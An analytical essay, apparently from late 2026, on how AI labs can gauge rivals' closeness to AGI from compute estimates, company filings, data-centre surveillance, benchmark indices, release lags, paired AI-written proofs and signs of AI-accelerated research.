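Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a lab spends on training a model. The formula is simple:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve, which is well below 100 percent because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

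100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

A rival can estimate the number of chips and their peak speed from outside, but it usually has to guess the rest. If utilisation could be anything from 30 to 50 percent, and the lab might be using anything from 20 to 100 percent of its chips for this run, the estimate of training compute ranges from 4.7 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations, a factor of about eight. Most of that spread comes from the share of chips, which varies by a factor of five.

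The uncertainty is probably larger than a factor of eight. Epoch AI's estimates of training costs assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error, they assume only 5 to 20 percent, because the chips spend much of that stage generating text. A rival that didn't know the mix of the two would have to allow for anything from 5 to 35 percent, which would raise the factor of eight to 35. The number format matters too, since an H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers but twice as many with 8-bit ones. So a rival could count every chip correctly and still misjudge the computation used in the training run by more than a factor of ten.

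### Which lab uses how much

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, so records of who bought the chips don't show which lab is using them. Total chip sales are even less informative, because the labs use only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at about 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025.

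Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five labs in December 2025, covering research, training and serving customers:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
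| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. The figures also go out of date quickly. By the same estimates, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a rival relying on a year-old figure could be off by a factor of about four, even if the figure was accurate at the time.

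The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on the judgement of OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch AI widened its range to allow for bias and error.

The memo seems roughly right, although it doesn't match the other evidence exactly. In the memo, Anthropic had about 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity, but press reports put its 2025 cloud computing spending at $6.8 billion, only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed themselves. The satellite evidence fits the memo better. The analysts attribute between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic at two Amazon sites, in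 Indiana and Mississippi, not counting the other chips it rents from Amazon and Google, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

### What companies have to tell investors

Company filings are harder to dismiss as hype than an interview with a chief executive, because a company that misleads investors in a filing can face serious legal trouble. Anthropic submitted its first filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

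Anthropic reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that expense went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

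That split is unusually useful to a rival. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. "Most" of $8.945 billion is at least about $4.5 billion, so Anthropic probably spent more on research and development compute in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Total compute spending was also rising within those six months. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first if the two figures cover the same costs.

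Dividing a lab's compute spending by the rental price of a chip gives an estimate of how many chips it uses. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so this comes to about 209,000 H100-equivalents. The 90 percent range is 145,000 to 298,000, partly because outsiders don't know what discount Anthropic gets.

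The filing's figures for future spending are much larger. By Forlini's account, Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that run for up to 20 years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion. The difference probably comes from what each counts. Forlini separately lists deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data centre leases worth $125.2 billion, and adding both to her total gives $788 billion to $813 billion. From either total, a rival can learn what Anthropic expects to need and can afford to promise, but little about what its models can do today.

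A lab's suppliers can also disclose what the lab has not. Months before Anthropic filed, reporters learned from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic was paying SpaceX for access to its data centres (WIRED, *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*). Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers. OpenAI describes itself that way, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely that Nvidia meant OpenAI.

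### What the chips were for, and what they bought

A rival that knows a lab's total compute still doesn't know how much of it goes into new models. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of models it released, and the same pattern holds at other labs. This makes a low share of chips in the formula above more realistic than a high one. It also means a lab could greatly increase its research without starting any training run that looks remarkable.

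Efficiency causes more trouble. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. In the table above, OpenAI has 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. At the slow rate, a lab could make up that whole difference by being about a year ahead in its methods. At the fast rate, three months would be enough. The fourteenfold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger would take about two years and five months at the slow rate, and about eight months at the fast one. (These are leads over the rival, which are hard to keep when researchers publish and change jobs. A lab doesn't gain anything on its rivals from progress that everybody shares.)

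The same chips also do more work over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in a headline finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work, a gain that a rival would have missed if it watched only the data center buildings.

Nor can anyone tell from outside whether the money was well spent. A failed training run uses as much electricity as a successful one. SpaceX is a good example of how spending can mislead. It owns the largest AI data centre in the world, which looks like evidence that Musk's lab is near the front. But that lab was probably only fifth in compute at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has since rented some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anyone who took SpaceX's spending on chips as a measure of its own lab's progress would have credited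 the lab with compute that its competitors were using. (The Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised many people in the opposite direction, with models better than they had expected from its chips.)

Labs can also have a strong commercial motive for buying chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute.

I think it follows that compute is much better at ruling labs out than at picking out the one that is close.

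Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 companies are trying to build AGI and that 95 percent of companies that get close would be among the five with the most compute. About a quarter of the companies are in the top five anyway, so learning that a rival is among them has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.25, or about 4. Learning that it isn't has a ratio of 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. Being in the top five therefore modestly raises the probability that a rival is close, while being outside it nearly rules that out. But a frontier lab deciding whether to stand down will mostly be looking at rivals in the top five, and it can't use this test to tell which of them are close.

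### Hidden data centres

An observer can rule out a rival only if it isn't hiding a large stock of chips. Hiding one is difficult because a new site produces evidence for a long time. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and Epoch AI judged the first building to be running in June 2025, 20 months later. A running site also gives off heat, which drones with thermal cameras can help detect.

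The capacity of some data centres is harder to estimate from outside. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio is a mix of weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary data centre buildings. Analysts had to combine land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment to estimate its capacity, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

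The chance of finding a site that somebody is trying to hide is hard to estimate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think detection may be difficult, and would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings. Epoch AI's database gives a rough sense of what a public search achieves. On 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. This isn't a detection rate, since the analysts concentrate on large sites and most owners aren't hiding anything. Intelligence agencies presumably do better. Labs may too, because they can buy a more private model from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That model also uses satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite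 Imagery*.

Missing public filings can make data centre capacity hard to estimate even when nobody is hiding it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant of China's data centres files no annual report with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

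Spreading the work over several sites weakens the physical evidence further. If the 100,000 chips in the earlier example were H100s, they would need about 145 megawatts. Splitting them among 20 sites would leave each site with 5,000 chips using about 7 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many such sites act as one, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, and Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for this pattern of traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. Only a few factories make the chips, which makes new ones easier to track, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

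Most of this concerns governments that want to cheat on a treaty. An American lab is unlikely to build a secret data centre, and it can hide its compute more easily by renting space in somebody else's building and not saying how much. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it, but the landlords know, and some of them are competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply its compute and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its computing needs. Google can therefore judge part of Anthropic's compute from its own invoices, while OpenAI has to estimate it from outside.

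## Benchmark scores and unreleased models

A rival's chips limit which models it could have built. To learn about the models it did build, a lab can buy access to the released ones and test them. Most of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are the most precise public evidence about a rival's progress, but they mostly cover models that outsiders can use. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both proving famous theorems with models that outsiders could not use.

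### Merging 41 tests into one scale

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

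expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark results, without using a model's release date, developer or training compute. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

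ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a model at 169 should score 99.3 percent on it and a model at 174 should score 99.8 percent, so the puzzles barely distinguish them. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 170, they should score 45 and 70 percent. Comparisons between the best models therefore depend mostly on the hardest few benchmarks.

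(Google DeepMind, one of the labs on the scale, funded the paper that introduced the method, and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch AI runs the index independently.)

### From points to months

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculated, so the lead in time was:

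5 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

This figure is rough. Earlier record holders have 90 percent ranges about six points wide. If these two scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the lead could be from about 0.8 to 9.2 points, or from three weeks to eight months. Scores also change as Epoch AI adds results. *The Epoch Brief* gives GPT-6 Astra 169 points, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166, a difference equivalent to about two and a half months.

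The conversion also assumes that progress continues at its usual speed. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June, and the record rose by 11.5 points over the next five months, roughly twice the usual rate. At that rate, five points take only about two months. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). It roughly tied Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* This ended Fable 5.2's four-month lead after eight days.

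OpenAI can't have done four months of research in eight days. It must have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or most of it, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the five-point gap was between Anthropic's newest work and older work by OpenAI.

Release schedules can create a gap in benchmark scores between two labs that are level. Suppose both labs improve by 14 points a year, and each releases its best model every six months, three months after the other. On each release day, the newer model is 3.5 points ahead. An observer would report a three-month lead that switched between the labs every three months, even though they were level throughout.

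A real lead should survive several releases by competitors, and few leads have been large by that standard. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, and that the next longest-leading model, OpenAI's o1, held it for a little over three months. Leads are longer when counted by lab, because a lab can break its own record. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI held the top score with four successive models from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026. But that six-month lead covers only released models, and Anthropic had a much better unreleased model for at least part of that time.

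The ranking also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). It ranked first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering. A lab that wanted to avoid standing down could choose whichever ranking suited it.

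### Tests that measure closeness

The index is mainly useful for ranking rivals. Epoch AI calls a score on its own "an abstract number", and no point on the scale marks AGI. Tests that compare AI with paid human work are more useful for judging how close a lab is to transformative AI.

One such test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Opus 5.5.

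Freelance projects are a narrow sample of paid work, because they come with written instructions and end with a file that somebody can inspect. Still, an increase from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year is strong evidence that AI is getting closer to meeting both OpenAI's definition of AGI and Karnofsky's test for jobs and wages.

Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with Anthropic's lead of only five points on a scale that reaches 174. On a hard benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the formula implies that five extra points raise a score from 21 to 42 percent. Treating the two results as separate evidence of Anthropic's lead would probably be double counting.

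METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by April 2026. If the trend has continued since that model's release in February, the longest horizon would have been about 30 hours by November.

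Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider once AI can complete software projects that take several weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which the trend would reach about ten months after reaching 30 hours. This is a rough guide to how close a lab is, but a much better one than an index score. However, the measurements are weakest for these long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest, and it called its confidence intervals "still very wide".

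A rival that already knows a model's combined benchmark score will also learn little from its time horizon. Donahue compared the two measures for 14 recent models and found an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.977), though some of that is because both rise over time.

Models have been less impressive at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models in October on tasks from Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. When Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 almost met a definition of AGI limited to intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but was still well behind people in some areas.

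Benchmark scores have risen rapidly despite these results, perhaps because AI has improved fastest on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured, mostly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to other work.

Labs also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a student to the SAT. Benchmark questions can also end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Some benchmarks are flawed themselves. Epoch AI reviewed eight, verified one, and found three flawed, while the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Training to the test and contamination make every lab look closer to transformative AI than it is, but they distort the gap between two labs only if one benefits more than the other.

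### The ceiling and the floor

Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026. They built its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text.

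Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the best it can do, but not its floor, the level it reliably meets. For automating a job, the floor may matter more. On a benchmark made up of single steps, a worker who gets 97 percent right scores almost the same as one who gets 99.5 percent right. But on 50-step projects that any mistake would ruin, the first worker would finish 22 percent and the second 78 percent. The real difference should be smaller, because agents can catch some of their own mistakes.

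Two labs could have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index while one is much closer to replacing its own researchers with AI. Being able to replace a lab's researchers is one of the ways a model can count as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy. A lab that wants to know how close its rival is should give the rival's model the same long task many times and count the failures.

### How far the public is behind the labs

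The release lag is the time between a lab first having a capability and outsiders being able to test it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group, guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the public hears of it. At 14 points a year, that delay equals 3.5 to 10.5 points on the index. If one lab waits three months and an equally capable lab waits nine, the second will look seven points worse.

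Kokotajlo's delay ends when the lab announces the capability, but outsiders may have to wait longer to test it. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Outsiders rarely know when a capability first existed, so the gaps they can measure are usually only a minimum for the release lag.

The Mythos models are the clearest case from 2026 of a lab having a capability before the public could use it. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview by early April but did not release it to the public. The first Mythos-class model that anyone could buy was Fable 5, released on 9 June, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. That was two months after the announcement, and longer after the capability first existed.

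Anthropic's public scores were out of date during those two months. In mid-April, its best model on the index was Opus 4.7, at about 156, while Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it appeared. If Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5, the index understated Anthropic's capabilities by more than six points, or more than five months of progress. OpenAI's long run at the top of the index would then have continued for two months after Anthropic had a better model than any OpenAI had released.

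Two outside organizations, Epoch AI and METR, tested Mythos Preview before its release, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, which draws on Anthropic's account of the model. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. That version's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A lab can therefore compare its own best internal model with its rival's best released model, which favours the lab making the comparison. If two labs are level and each releases its models six months late, each will find itself seven points ahead of the other, and both could sincerely decide that no rival is close enough for a promise like OpenAI's to apply. To correct for this, each lab has to guess how much better its rival's unreleased models are.

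Kokotajlo expects the delay to grow as labs get closer to AGI, because their leaders will have strong reasons for secrecy and automated research will involve fewer people who could leak. He wants companies to promise that, once they reach a certain score, they will publish their best internal results on every capability of interest. OpenAI did a small part of this in November when it published its pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict text.

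### What outsiders lose when releases stop

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing general releases, which leaves the release lag for its most advanced models with no set end. Eadicicco reports that the company's stated reason is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic had already limited the unguarded Mythos version to vetted groups while selling Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans.

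During the pause, Anthropic's best public score may stay at 174 even if its internal models improve. If they improve at the usual rate for six months, the public score will be seven points below that of its best internal model. If OpenAI meanwhile kept releasing models at the same rate, it would appear to pull six months ahead even if the two labs were still level.

A competitor also can no longer buy access to the newest model to run its own tests, such as setting it long tasks and counting the failures, and it is unlikely to be among the groups that Anthropic vets. There will also be fewer independent reports from ordinary users. Anthropic may still publish scores, but it would choose which ones.

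A long gap without a new model has also become less informative. When a lab releases its models as soon as it can, a long gap is some evidence that it has nothing much better. Under the pause, Anthropic would release nothing whether its next model was slightly better or far better, so the gap has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those two possibilities.

The pause could be a sign that Anthropic has a powerful unreleased model. Pausing costs a lab more if it has a model that customers would pay for than if it has nothing to release. But this is weak evidence, because Amodei has wanted the whole industry to slow down since at least September, and a pause supports his case whether or not Anthropic has such a model. Amodei notes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so outsiders will have some information about what it has in private.

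### Proofs that arrive in pairs

A lab can also show what an internal model can do by publishing the model's work. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely assumed to be true, implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can hold at once. The refutation showed that a faster method exists. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

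Four weeks later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a table of numbers by almost the same formula. A computer can find the determinant of a large table with reasonably few additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the number of these operations needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

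New mathematical proofs are hard to fake. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, can confirm that every step is valid. In Karnofsky's terms, such proofs are also some evidence that AI is getting closer to doing the work of human scientists. But they mainly show the best a model can do, because a lab can let it try thousands of times and keep the one proof that passes. A rival doesn't know how many attempts or how much compute that took. Few other parts of science have a checker as reliable as Lean.

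The near-simultaneous results could mean that OpenAI and Anthropic are level. If one were four months ahead and both had been trying all along, the leader should have solved each problem about four months earlier. But there are at least three other possible explanations for the timing.

Both labs may have tried the same problems at the same time. Solving a famous open problem is an obvious way to show off a new model, and a success in one area draws attention to related problems. If both labs had been able to prove VP ≠ VNP since the summer but neither tried until November, the two proofs would be evidence that both were past that level, but not that they were equally far past it. Selection also exaggerates the pattern, because people remember matching results better than unmatched ones. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research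 system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008, and it mentions no matching announcement from OpenAI.

The labs also choose when to publish. Suppose two labs each finish a proof on a random day within the same two months and publish immediately. They will publish on the same day only about one time in 60. It is far more likely that at least one lab had its proof of VP ≠ VNP ready and released it because the other was publishing. The dates for 3-SAT have a similar problem. Anthropic's 16 October is a date of discovery, while OpenAI's 26 October is a date of release, so OpenAI may have found its algorithm before Anthropic or after. (The two labs announced their cryptography findings jointly on 5 December, so the timing of that pair is no evidence at all.)

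Ideas may also have passed between the labs. Researchers change jobs and talk to friends, and a lab that heard even a rumour that a rival had refuted the hypothesis would know which answer to look for and that the search was worth the compute. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release, so people who know the main idea can rework it quickly. Anthropic's date rules out copying from OpenAI's publication, but not an earlier leak in either direction. If the two algorithms relied on the same unusual trick, a leak would be more likely, although two models trained on much the same mathematics could also find it independently.

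These explanations weaken the inference without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs within a month of each other would produce two such pairs 60 percent of the time, and that two labs six months apart would do so 30 percent of the time because of timing and rumours. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if the two gaps seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the smaller one would rise to 67 percent. The evidence against a much larger gap is stronger. A lab two years behind would probably have failed to prove either result even after hearing that its rival had succeeded, so OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to be that far apart.

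## Signs that AI is speeding up a lab's own research

The few months that may separate OpenAI from Anthropic would matter much more if AI were speeding up their research. Suppose Lab A is four months ahead of Lab B when its AI becomes good enough to double its pace of research. By the time Lab B reaches the same level four months later, Lab A has made progress that would have taken eight months at the old pace. Lab B is still four months behind on the calendar, because it gets the same boost at the same level, but the gap in capability has doubled.

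Many people regard AI R&D automation as the most telling sign that a lab is close to transformative AI. The term covers the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, and the resulting speed-up. This speed-up makes forecasts based on past trends misleading. A rival that was three years from AGI at the old pace would be eighteen months away at double that pace, and closer if the pace kept rising.

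The main objection is that research also takes chips and time. AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the lab still has to run it. If waiting for experiments takes half of a project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude writes so much code at the company that human review has become a bottleneck.

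Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI does more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. A shortage of compute would weaken the second step, because extra labour adds little without chips to test ideas on. He thinks recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this objection, since the company seems to have roughly doubled its pace without running into the limit. But compute could still become the bottleneck later. So he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he used to, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence.

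### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains an unusually exact measure of the speed-up. One of the two ways to reach its threshold for automated research is "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace of AI progress that makes further acceleration likely. The new pace, observed or expected, must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

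Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. The normal growth comes from tripling compute and making methods three times as efficient.

Doubling the productivity of the lab's researchers would probably achieve much less. If compute still only triples, 81-fold growth in effective compute requires methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. If methods improved only twice as fast as usual, effective compute would grow 27-fold (3 × 9), which is one and a half years' progress. Researchers who are twice as productive may not even improve methods twice as fast, because they have to share the same chips for their experiments.

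### Anthropic's own figures

*When AI builds itself* contains an unusual amount of internal data. The main figures are:

| Measure | Result | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
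| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | Median of 4 times, among 130 employees in March 2026 | Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | People had fixed the goal and the measure of success |
| Proposing a better next step than a researcher took | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone off course |

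These figures suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. In a separate sample of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

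The eightfold increase in code is the easiest figure to misread. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity. Others at METR disagree.

How much an eightfold increase in code raises research output depends on how much coding matters and how well it can substitute for other work. If coding and all other work matter equally and can partly substitute for each other, a researcher's output might be the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding has only a quarter of the weight, the figure is 8^0.25, or about 1.7. If instead each piece of code needs a fixed amount of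 other work, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, however fast the AI was. An eightfold increase is therefore evidence against such a fixed requirement, unless much of the new code is useless.

Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. By October, staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

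### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff had much more access to Anthropic than any rival is likely to get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not test those models.

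Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

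METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, that would mean it would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest.

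The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offered another explanation for METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts begun that year. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which labs train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same kind of training. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then.

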